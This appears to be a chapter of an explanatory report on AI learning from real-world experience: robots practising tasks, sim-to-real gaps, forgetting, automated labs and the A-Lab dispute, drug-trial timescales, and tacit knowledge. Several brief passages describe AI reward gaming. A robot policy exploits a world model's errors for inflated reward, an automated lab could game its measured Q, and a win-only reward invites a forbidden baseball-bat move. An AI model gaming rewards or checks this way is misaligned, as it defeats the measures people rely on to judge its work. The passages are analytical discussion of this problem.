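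The robotics company Physical Intelligence took on longer tasks and used more human help. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt, so the robot received a higher total reward if it finished sooner.

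A single verdict after several minutes of work doesn't show which movements helped. Amin and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained before success. Suppose it estimates 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it estimates 60. The advantage of those ten steps is

−10 + (−60) − (−100) = +30

so the robot is 30 steps further ahead than expected. The trainer labels movements as "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" if it doesn't, and the model learns to produce both kinds. At work, it receives the "positive" label and so produces the better kind. This lets the model learn from its failures as well as its successes.

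The table compares what people contributed to FIND and to two of Physical Intelligence's experiments.

| | FIND | T-shirts and shorts | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice attempts | 456 in a typical run | 600 over two rounds | 1,920 over two rounds |
| Attempts with human corrections | None | None | 720 |
| Judge of success | Language model | People | People |
| Resets | 30 human rescues | People | People |
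| Improvement | Success rate up from 55% to 71.9% | 50% more successes per hour | Twice as many successes per hour |

Before this practice, Physical Intelligence's model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, followed by more demonstrations of each task. Demonstrations are especially useful for motor skills because few people could write down exactly how they do something like fold a shirt. Practice then more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and a wider range of laundry. In another experiment, after 1,200 attempts without any corrections, the robot folded a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed.

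These are very few attempts by the standards of language models. Bailey and colleagues' self-play theorem prover made millions of proof attempts. A robot can learn from hundreds because its model is already fairly competent and only needs refining. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little and rely on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. This is the exploration limit again, and it is harder to overcome when each attempt takes minutes.

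### Where robots and cars stand

The best robots now work well in some narrow settings. Amin and colleagues' system made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of their tasks. But even at 95%, a robot would complete ten such tasks in a row only about 60% of the time if nobody corrected its errors.

Kyle Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, can control robots on basic tasks without specific training for them. Vedder attributes this to pretraining on first-person video of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots, so the ability still depends on human data.

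Driverless cars have far more real-world experience. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, and the company's own analyses have found that they are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

However, a low crash rate mostly reflects everyday situations and is weaker evidence about rare ones, such as a freeway blocked by police cars. Sensor data on rare events accumulates slowly, even for a company with a large fleet. If a situation arises once in ten million miles, 100 million miles will contain only about ten examples, and each may look different. A human driver can often handle a police blockade on the first attempt by understanding what the police are trying to do.

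### Simulation or the real world

Researchers disagree about where robots should practice. Sutton and Javed argue for the real world, based on their "big world hypothesis". In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they describe the world as massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it as it encounters new parts of the world.

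Sutton also objects to building world models as simulators of low-level physics. In a July talk, he called that idea extremely narrow, the journalist 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. Sutton thinks a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" In OaK, the design he proposes, an agent sets its own sub-problems, learns skills that solve them, and uses those skills to plan in large steps. He acknowledged that nobody can build the complete system yet and that human-level AI might take another five, ten or even 20 years.

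Vedder instead expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation of people followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Robotics has no equivalent of the web to supply human data, and Vedder thinks it is unrealistic for people to correct a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable. Vedder proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there, and then returning it to the real world.

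A simulator can run many copies of a scene at once, and nothing breaks when a robot drops a mug. It can also start eight attempts from exactly the same position, as group-relative training requires, whereas a real table can't be reset exactly. *RESET* (2026) applies a version of Vedder's plan. The system rebuilds a scene in simulation from one real demonstration, improves the robot's program there, and runs the result on real hardware. It produced programs for four robots, three of which had no demonstration of their own.

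#### The gap between simulation and reality

A robot that works in simulation can fail in the real world because the simulator gets something wrong. Suppose a gripper holds a mug of mass m between two fingers that each press with force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction, the mug stays up only if

2μN ≥ mg

where g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. For a half-kilogram mug and a simulated μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the reward also favours a gentle grip, training will settle just above that figure. But if the real μ is 0.3, each finger needs 8.2 newtons, and the mug slips.

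A common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings so that the robot learns to cope with all of them. If the friction coefficient μ can be as low as 0.2, the robot learns to press with at least 12.3 newtons. That force holds every mug in the simulated range, but it might crush a paper cup. The alternative is to measure the friction, which is contingent information and so has to come from the real object.

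Learned world models have the same weakness. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot's control program may exploit a world model's errors to get inflated reward estimates. This is reward gaming, with the simulator as the flawed checker. Longer practice can make it worse because the program has more chances to find the errors. The only sure test is to run the program on a real robot.

A simulator only has to be accurate about whatever affects the task to be useful, even though the big world hypothesis is surely right that no simulator can include everything. That accuracy seems achievable for stacking cubes, harder for cloth and liquids, and very hard for a home full of people. Neither side yet has decisive evidence. FIND and Physical Intelligence's robots both began with imitation, which Sutton wants to avoid, and then improved through real-world practice, which Vedder expects simulation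 to beat.

### Learning without forgetting

A robot that keeps learning for years also has to retain what it already knows. Catastrophic forgetting occurs because a neural network stores many skills in the same weights. When the network trains only on a new task, the loss doesn't penalize weight changes that damage its old skills.

A network with two weights can show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and training reaches it by setting both weights to 1. Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the network now gives 1 on task A instead of 2. Training on a mix of examples from A and B would have found the weights (0, 2), which solve both tasks.

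Mixing in old examples, known as replay, is the standard remedy, but as the store of examples grows, the system has to spend more of its training on them. The two robot systems used replay and also limited how far their models could drift. Fang and colleagues froze π0.5 and trained only the small correction network. Amin and colleagues restarted from the original pretrained model in every round and retrained it on all the data collected for the task. These precautions are sensible for a few rounds of practice on known tasks, but they mostly avoid the problem of continual learning rather than solve it.

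A model can lose knowledge even when its task stays the same. Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026), in *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, saved every checkpoint of a weather model during its training. For some storms, the model learned information about intensity and later lost it. Someone who checked only the average error could easily miss this loss, because extreme storms make up a tiny part of the world's weather.

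Sutton and Javed think they can prevent forgetting with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which resets a few of a network's least useful units as it trains. The algorithm was originally meant to fix a different problem: networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. A robot that learns for years would need to avoid both problems, and the experiments with shirts, boxes and mugs were too short to test for either.

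## Learning from laboratory experiments and clinical trials

AI systems can learn from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, but the results arrive slowly and are easy to misread. A robot that drops a mug can try again within a minute, while a chemist may wait hours for powders to react in a furnace, and a doctor may wait a year to find out whether a drug slows a disease.

### The loop of an automated laboratory

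A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle of six steps, which amount to these four:

1. **Propose.** The software chooses an experiment on the basis of what it has learned so far and turns it into instructions for the machines.
2. **Make.** Robots prepare the sample.
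3. **Measure.** Instruments test the sample, and software interprets the readings.
4. **Update.** The software revises its estimates and returns to the first step.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is probably the best-known example. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product. An X-ray machine measured the product, and two machine-learning models estimated which compounds it contained and in what proportions.

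If no recipe gave a product containing more than half target material, another algorithm planned further attempts. It was based on the assumption that powders react two at a time, and it kept a database of the reactions the lab had observed. For example, the early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediate compounds that left only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

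A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of its 57 target materials. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of these and the feedback loop added only six, so most of the success came from what chemists had already published. A-Lab used the results to update its database and choose the next recipe, but apparently not to retrain the models that proposed the first recipes.

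### Laboratories run by agents

In newer laboratories, a language model often plans the experiments. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, by the journalist 张梦然 (2026), describes a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and revises its designs. Its software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the volume of liquid in each well. Before the robot moves, the software checks the plan for errors such as collisions or drawing up air instead of liquid.

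In an experiment with myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system seemed to have found better molecules, but control samples showed that these molecules did not recognise their target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Researchers still check the plans and supervise the robot, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). An experiment can take many steps to produce one result, so the step count is weak evidence of how much the system learned.

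Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), Eve chooses questions about baker's yeast, recommends experiments to answer them and uses the results to refine its knowledge.

Google's system seems to have used its results to change its next plan, and Eve seems to have used its results to update its store of knowledge. There is no sign that either system retrained a language model, probably because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. At A-Lab's rate of about 21 experiments a day, it would take more than six months to collect 4,096 results, the number of responses StepFun sampled for each round of updates. Self-driving laboratories therefore often rely on much smaller statistical models,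 which can learn from a few dozen measurements.

### Had A-Lab discovered anything?

The original A-Lab paper, published in November 2023, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems". Chemistry World reported in 2024 that he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others had repeated the analysis and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

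The dispute was mainly about how A-Lab read its X-ray measurements. Atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart at an angle θ given by

2d sin θ = λ

With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), a spacing of 3.00 ångströms gives an angle of 14.87°, and a spacing of 3.01 gives 14.82°. Replacing one metal with another of similar size may therefore barely move the peaks. An analyst identifies the contents of a powder by assuming a mixture of crystals, calculating its pattern and adjusting the assumptions until the pattern fits the measurements. A different mixture can sometimes fit equally well.

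Palgrave described A-Lab's automated fitting as "completely novice human level". He also objected that its calculations gave each metal its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in many real compounds different metals share positions at random. He estimated that two-thirds of the predicted materials were just ordered versions of compounds already known in disordered form.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

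Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) withdrew part of the original claim in *Author Correction*, published in January. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 successes and found four inconclusive. They removed a further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

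The correction mostly supports the claim that A-Lab made its targets, but not the claim that it discovered them. It also defines success fairly generously. A partly disordered version of a target counts, and many samples contained prominent by-products. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can work as a whole, not as evidence of how many new materials it found.

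*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories need better identification of compounds, checks for novelty and independent replication. It is unclear how many laboratories have changed their methods because of the dispute. Google's use of controls is the right kind of precaution, though there is no evidence that A-Lab prompted it. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds.

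### The experimenter's regress

To know whether A-Lab had made a compound, a chemist had to trust the lab's X-ray analysis. If nobody had made the compound before, there was no known sample on which to test that analysis. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. He had studied physicists who disagreed about whether a detector had picked up gravitational waves. To check whether the detector worked, they had to compare its result with the correct one, which they needed a working detector to find.

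A-Lab had no measured X-ray patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the computed structures. If a calculation wrongly gave each metal its own positions in the crystal, the same mistake went into both the prediction and the pattern used to check it, so the check could not reliably reveal the error.

Scientists usually escape the regress by testing an instrument on something they already understand. A-Lab could have analysed known mixtures and disordered crystals to measure how often it misread them. A second kind of measurement also helps if it has different weaknesses. Szymanski and colleagues say that the results for the four doubtful compounds were inconclusive "from XRD alone" (X-ray diffraction). Controls provide a similar check. If a molecule that shouldn't bind to the target gives as strong a signal as the promising ones, something is wrong with the test.

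None of this gives certainty, because the new sample may differ from the known ones in a way that matters. A physical measurement is a less reliable reward than it first appears, because the software that interprets the signal can report the wrong properties for a metal or molecule. If A-Lab had trained on its own assessments, up to four of its 40 reported successes might have been false rewards.

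### How quickly results arrive

Suppose 1,000 machines each run a ten-second software test, over and over, for a year. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the number of verdicts is

1,000 × 31,536,000 / 10 ≈ 3.15 billion

The table compares this with slower sources of feedback, assuming all run without interruption. The last column gives the time needed for one batch of the size StepFun used.

| Source of feedback | Verdicts per year | Time for 4,096 verdicts |
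|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machines running ten-second tests | 3.15 billion | 41 seconds |
| One robot making an attempt a minute | 525,600 | 2.8 days |
| A-Lab, at its 2023 rate | About 7,600 | 6.5 months |
| Late-stage drug trials, one after another | About 0.3 | 13,000 years |

The robot's rate is realistic, since FIND made 456 attempts in six hours. Laboratory rates vary widely. One system can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per working day, about ten times A-Lab's rate. Running without interruption is harder. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock but still rely on people to fix them.

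An X-ray pattern or a trial with hundreds of patients provides far more information than a pass/fail verdict, but even a detailed result can't guide the next experiment until it arrives.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine (2026), which uses AI to develop drugs, announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in its Phase III trial of rentosertib, the large, late-stage test that usually comes before approval. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI helped choose the protein that the drug blocks, and a generative model designed the molecule.

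Insilico Medicine (2026) said in July that it typically finds a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in the process. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

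The company identified the target protein at the end of 2019. It later ran a Phase IIa trial in which 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients.

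The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. If half receive the drug and patients vary as much as before, random error in the comparison should be about a third as large as in the earlier trial. Insilico expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have initial results in December 2029. The 39 months from the first dose to those results divide up roughly as follows:

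26 months to enrol patients + 12 months to treat the last one + 1 month to analyse the data

A model trying to learn from a trial's result would still have difficulty working out what caused it. A failed trial could mean that the protein was the wrong target, the molecule was poor, the dose was wrong or the patients were unsuitable. Insilico also plans to measure proteins in the patients' samples, which may help to distinguish these explanations.

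### What can make experiments faster

AI may shorten enrolment, which takes up most of the rentosertib trial. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software could match patients to trials by searching their medical records. Carol Satler, who leads the rentosertib programme, predicted that the trial would need about 50 sites, or one new patient per site every four months. If better matching cut enrolment to three months, the trial could finish in 16 months instead of 39.

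Running experiments in parallel also helps, mostly by allowing more options to be tested at once. A hundred simultaneous trials would produce a hundred results in the time of one, but none of those results could inform the design of the other trials. A-Lab could heat more samples at once if it had more than four furnaces, but each sample would still need four hours.

Another option is to choose experiments that are more informative. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on an idea's plausibility, the cost of testing it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A simple version of the last two is

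value = (uncertainty now − expected uncertainty afterwards) / cost

Suppose that one of eight ingredients is contaminated and each is equally likely to be the one. Replacing them one at a time takes 4.4 experiments on average to find it, while replacing half of the remaining candidates each time always takes three. A-Lab avoided unnecessary experiments in a similar way. When a recipe produced intermediates it had already seen, it could often infer the rest of the reaction, which eliminated up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. However, this approach can only identify causes that are already on the list of possible explanations. If the problem was actually a faulty furnace, the three experiments could lead to the wrong conclusion that an ingredient was contaminated.

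Simulation can eliminate poor candidates before anyone makes them, as it did for both A-Lab and Insilico, but it also needs correcting. A-Lab tried to make a compound called La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and got LaMnO₃ every time. These failures exposed an error in the calculations, which had rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable even though chemists have often made it.

### What stays slow

Better software can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients through a year of treatment. Researchers can sometimes get results sooner by measuring an early sign, such as lung capacity, instead of the final outcome, such as survival. But this is a less reliable test, because a drug might improve the early sign without helping patients live longer.

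Detecting rare events requires large numbers of patients. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, there is an 85% chance (0.999¹⁶⁰) that a trial that gives it to 160 people will have no cases. About 3,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance of at least one case. A simulation can't replace these patients unless it already includes whatever causes the side effect.

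Safety and ethics also limit exploration. A coding model can fail six of eight attempts and learn from all of them, but researchers can't give eight patients different doses just to see which ones do harm. They first have to gather evidence in cells, animals and small groups of patients, and each stage takes time. Animal experiments are hard to automate. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation still works mostly for some kinds of chemistry.

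### More ideas than anyone can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK about how AI had changed their work. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

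The survey may overstate the effect of AI. The researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users, and most of the researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI. But the results are consistent with AI speeding up thinking and writing more than experiments. Also, 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time verifying the AI's output.

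A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if scientists can tell which ones to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and 5% of its ideas are correct. It will confirm about one a year, whether AI gives it 40 ideas or 400. If AI could rank the ideas well enough to raise the success rate to 15%, the laboratory would confirm about three a year with the same equipment. But to learn to rank them that well, AI would need the results of earlier experiments, including the failures.

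## Knowledge that is unwritten or kept private

Scientists publish few of their failed experiments, and their papers often omit details that made the successful ones work. Pretraining data for language models therefore contains little of this knowledge. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it into words, or cannot. Other knowledge is proprietary, meaning that its owners have recorded it but keep it private. AI systems can recover some tacit knowledge through practice, while the main obstacle to proprietary knowledge is lack of access.

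### Why people can't say everything they know

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cycling is a standard example. A cyclist moving at speed v and leaning at an angle θ stays balanced by following a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the strength of gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

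Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. He is the sociologist who described the experimenter's regress.

- **Relational** knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know.
- **Somatic** knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists could in principle explain it.
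- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a community, as the rules for using a language naturally do. Collins doesn't foresee anyone making it explicit, though he doesn't rule it out.

Most skills combine these kinds of knowledge. A cyclist in a city needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to anticipate what drivers will do. Collins thinks people long confused the three kinds because they feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge.

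### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Collins began by studying the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

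Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one, and they often needed more help after their first attempts failed. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work and the group gave up.

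In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the papers lacked. People who had visited another laboratory knew to mount a large, heavy capacitor on a frame close to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) would stop the laser from working.

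The experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory had great difficulty making its electrodes because its source had given the impression that their shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked.

Scientists withheld some of the information deliberately. One said to Collins that he always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles were mostly meant to establish who had built the laser first, so their failure as instructions doesn't prove that better instructions would have failed too. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. Even so, an American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors and then decided to use a different electrode material.

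### Recovering what people left out

Suppose a laser works only if ten details are right, and a builder has an even chance of getting each one right. Only one random attempt in 1,024 will succeed, and the failures may all look the same. If the builder learns seven of the details on a visit, one attempt in eight will succeed. This is another example of the exploration limit, and it may explain why a short visit was more useful than several papers.

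An AI system can reduce the search by asking people questions, but it may not know what to ask. It can also watch people work or take more measurements. If it measures the inductance of each circuit, for example, it can learn something from a laser that doesn't light. An automated laboratory could also record every setting it uses, including those a scientist wouldn't think to mention. Those records would make its own results easier to repeat, but they wouldn't recover what people did before.

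#### Measuring sapphire

A later case shows how far trial and error might go. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, studied the measurement of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, Q, which is higher when vibrations in the crystal die away more slowly. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

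The crystal hangs from a thread in a vacuum chamber, and the thread, the clamp and the remaining air all take energy from it. To a good approximation,

1 / measured Q = 1 / crystal's Q + 1 / apparatus's Q

where the apparatus's Q is what the instrument would read if the crystal itself lost no energy. If the crystal's Q is 400 million but the apparatus's is only 21 million, the instrument reads about 20 million.

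Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow scientist later worked in Glasgow for two separate weeks. In June 1999 they measured a Q of over 100 million. The Glasgow team had learned to use a much shorter thread and to accept a poorer vacuum in exploratory runs, which halved the time spent pumping out air. They had also learned patience from the Moscow scientist, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted that a reading was as high as it would go.

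An automated laboratory might well have discovered these methods on its own. It could vary the thread, clamp and pressure, and use the measured Q as its reward. This would be an unusually good reward because honest mistakes nearly always lower the reading. The laboratory could still game the reward, and Collins notes that a false time scale would make cheating very easy. Experiments would also be slow, at most 15 a day, because each run would take about 75 minutes of pumping and 20 minutes of measurement.

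The Glasgow team also had a reason to keep trying, because they had come to trust the Russian result after a few days in Moscow and went on trusting it through months of failure. Knowing that somebody has succeeded can justify a search that would otherwise look hopeless. That knowledge usually comes from people, and it would help an AI system that has to divide its time among many experiments.

### Relearning bodily skills

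A robot can learn to balance or grip without a person explaining how. It can try a movement, measure the result and adjust, as the robots that practised with mugs and laundry did. Even with an explanation, it would have to relearn many skills, because a description of what human fingers feel is of little use to a robot with a two-fingered gripper. Robots may therefore learn physical skills better from experience than from text. Demonstrations still help a great deal, and the robots described earlier all began with them.

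A machine can also reach the same result in a different way. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a bread-making machine in the 1980s, a software developer apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the engineers got a similar effect by adding ribs inside the container.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes Collins's view that bodily skill is explicable in principle. It argues that discrete if-then rules, however many there are, can never capture a skill in which many continuous quantities affect one another. The paper is right that trying to write such a rule book is futile. If a skill depends on ten quantities and the rules divide each into 20 levels, the book needs 20¹⁰ entries, or about ten trillion. But the claim that rules can never capture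 the skill seems too strong. Equations can describe continuous relationships exactly, as the cycling formula does, and a robot's control program is a finite list of instructions that runs on a digital computer. A machine can use these descriptions even though a human learner can't.

### Norms that only people can set

Collins argues that a machine could do much of a master baker's work but couldn't judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That standard comes from the people who buy and eat the bread, not from chemistry.

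His example from martial arts shows why a reward may miss such standards. A fighter could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but other fighters wouldn't accept this as a proper move. A system rewarded only for winning would have no reason to avoid the bat. Someone could add a rule against bats, but the community's sense of fairness covers many cases that nobody has listed.

Experiments on physical objects can't reveal these norms, because many of them could have been different. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided that everyone does the same. If a community has 20 independent conventions like this, 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, would work, and a system needs 20 bits of information to identify the one the community uses. Agents trained only against copies of themselves could settle on conventions that work among themselves but confuse everyone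 else.

A system could learn norms by acting among people and watching how they respond. Silver and Sutton would count this as experience, but the signal still comes from people. The system would also have to keep learning, because norms change.

Language models have a large advantage here because pretraining exposes them to the ways many communities write and argue. A developer that skips pretraining, as Ineffable Intelligence intends to, would have to replace that exposure with a great deal of social contact.

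### Has machine learning escaped Polanyi's paradox?

In 2014, the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly. A programmer had to specify every step of a task, which nobody could do for recognising a face or making a persuasive argument. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, writes that newer AI systems, by contrast, are "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" because they learn from examples. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still uses the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing.

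Autor seems right that learning from examples removes the need for stated rules, but people usually supply the examples. A system that learns persuasion from a million essays avoids the need for rules by using more human data. AlphaZero is a stronger case for learning without people, because it acquired good judgement in chess from self-play. This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas no comparable rule determines whether an argument is persuasive.

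Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, his definition requires that one internal state explain all the cases a rule covers, instead of a separate state for each case. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding argues that the design of language models allows them to. Collins, by contrast, would not say that machines have knowledge, because machines don't share people's social life. This disagreement matters more for how people should describe a system's abilities than for what the system can do.

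The paradox also applies to a network that has learned a skill people couldn't explain. Its developer can measure how well it performs the skill but usually can't read the skill from its weights. The network's own explanations aren't reliable either, so the developer has to check the skill by its results.

#### Learning from what experts do

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could put experts' tacit knowledge into words. They used conversations between maths tutors and children aged roughly six to eleven, each ending with a mistake by the child. Expert teachers had written how they would respond. GPT-4o analysed these responses alongside those of novice tutors and listed the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared this list with one that earlier researchers had developed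 by interviewing expert tutors.

They then gave different lists to groups of about 90 people who had never tutored maths, and gave another group no list. The novices who used GPT-4o's list came closer to the experts' scores than those who used the interview-based list. GPT-4o also wrote better responses when it followed the steps it had drawn from the conversations. The benefit seems to have come mainly from how the experts communicated with the children.

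GPT-4o also scored the answers, so it may have favoured advice in its own style, although the researchers compared its ratings with those of human tutors. The interview-based list was only one attempt to record what experts know. Still, the result fits Polanyi's claim that experts' actions contain more knowledge than their explanations do. It also suggests that recording experts at work, instead of asking them for rules, is a practical way to recover that knowledge. A model trained on those recordings would still be learning from human-generated data.

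### Tests of practical know-how

Some benchmarks try to measure practical knowledge with troubleshooting questions that practitioners write about laboratory problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on some of these benchmarks. But a written question can only test knowledge that someone has put into words. A model that answers correctly may have learned relational knowledge that used to be hard to find, but its answer doesn't show that it could guide someone's physical technique.

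Hong and colleagues ran a trial in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks, with safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The assessors didn't know which group each person was in.

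| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Task with the clearest advantage for AI | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. After the trial, the researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

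Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, above any single AI model. This fits Collins's observation in his sapphire study that showing someone what to do can convey information that words, diagrams and photographs can't. The models also gave some wrong advice, so the limits of written instruction were not the only problem.

For work on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to AI models beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks. The novices with access also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't always make good use of the models' knowledge.

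The two studies suggest that a model's written knowledge transfers much better to tasks on a screen than to tasks at a laboratory bench. But the studies used different tasks and participants, and very few people in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence, with or without AI. The models were also well behind those of late 2026, and a newer model that could watch the work through a camera might help much more. Neither study tested what a robot could learn from its own attempts.

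### Knowledge that has an owner

A company's process recipe may be written down in full, but an AI system lacks it because the company won't share it, and better reasoning doesn't change that. How well experience can replace proprietary knowledge depends on what the knowledge is about.

| Proprietary knowledge | Could a system recover it without access? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | Often, or it could find another recipe that works | The cost of many experiments |
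| Results of failed trials | Only by repeating the failures | Time, and harm to patients in medicine |
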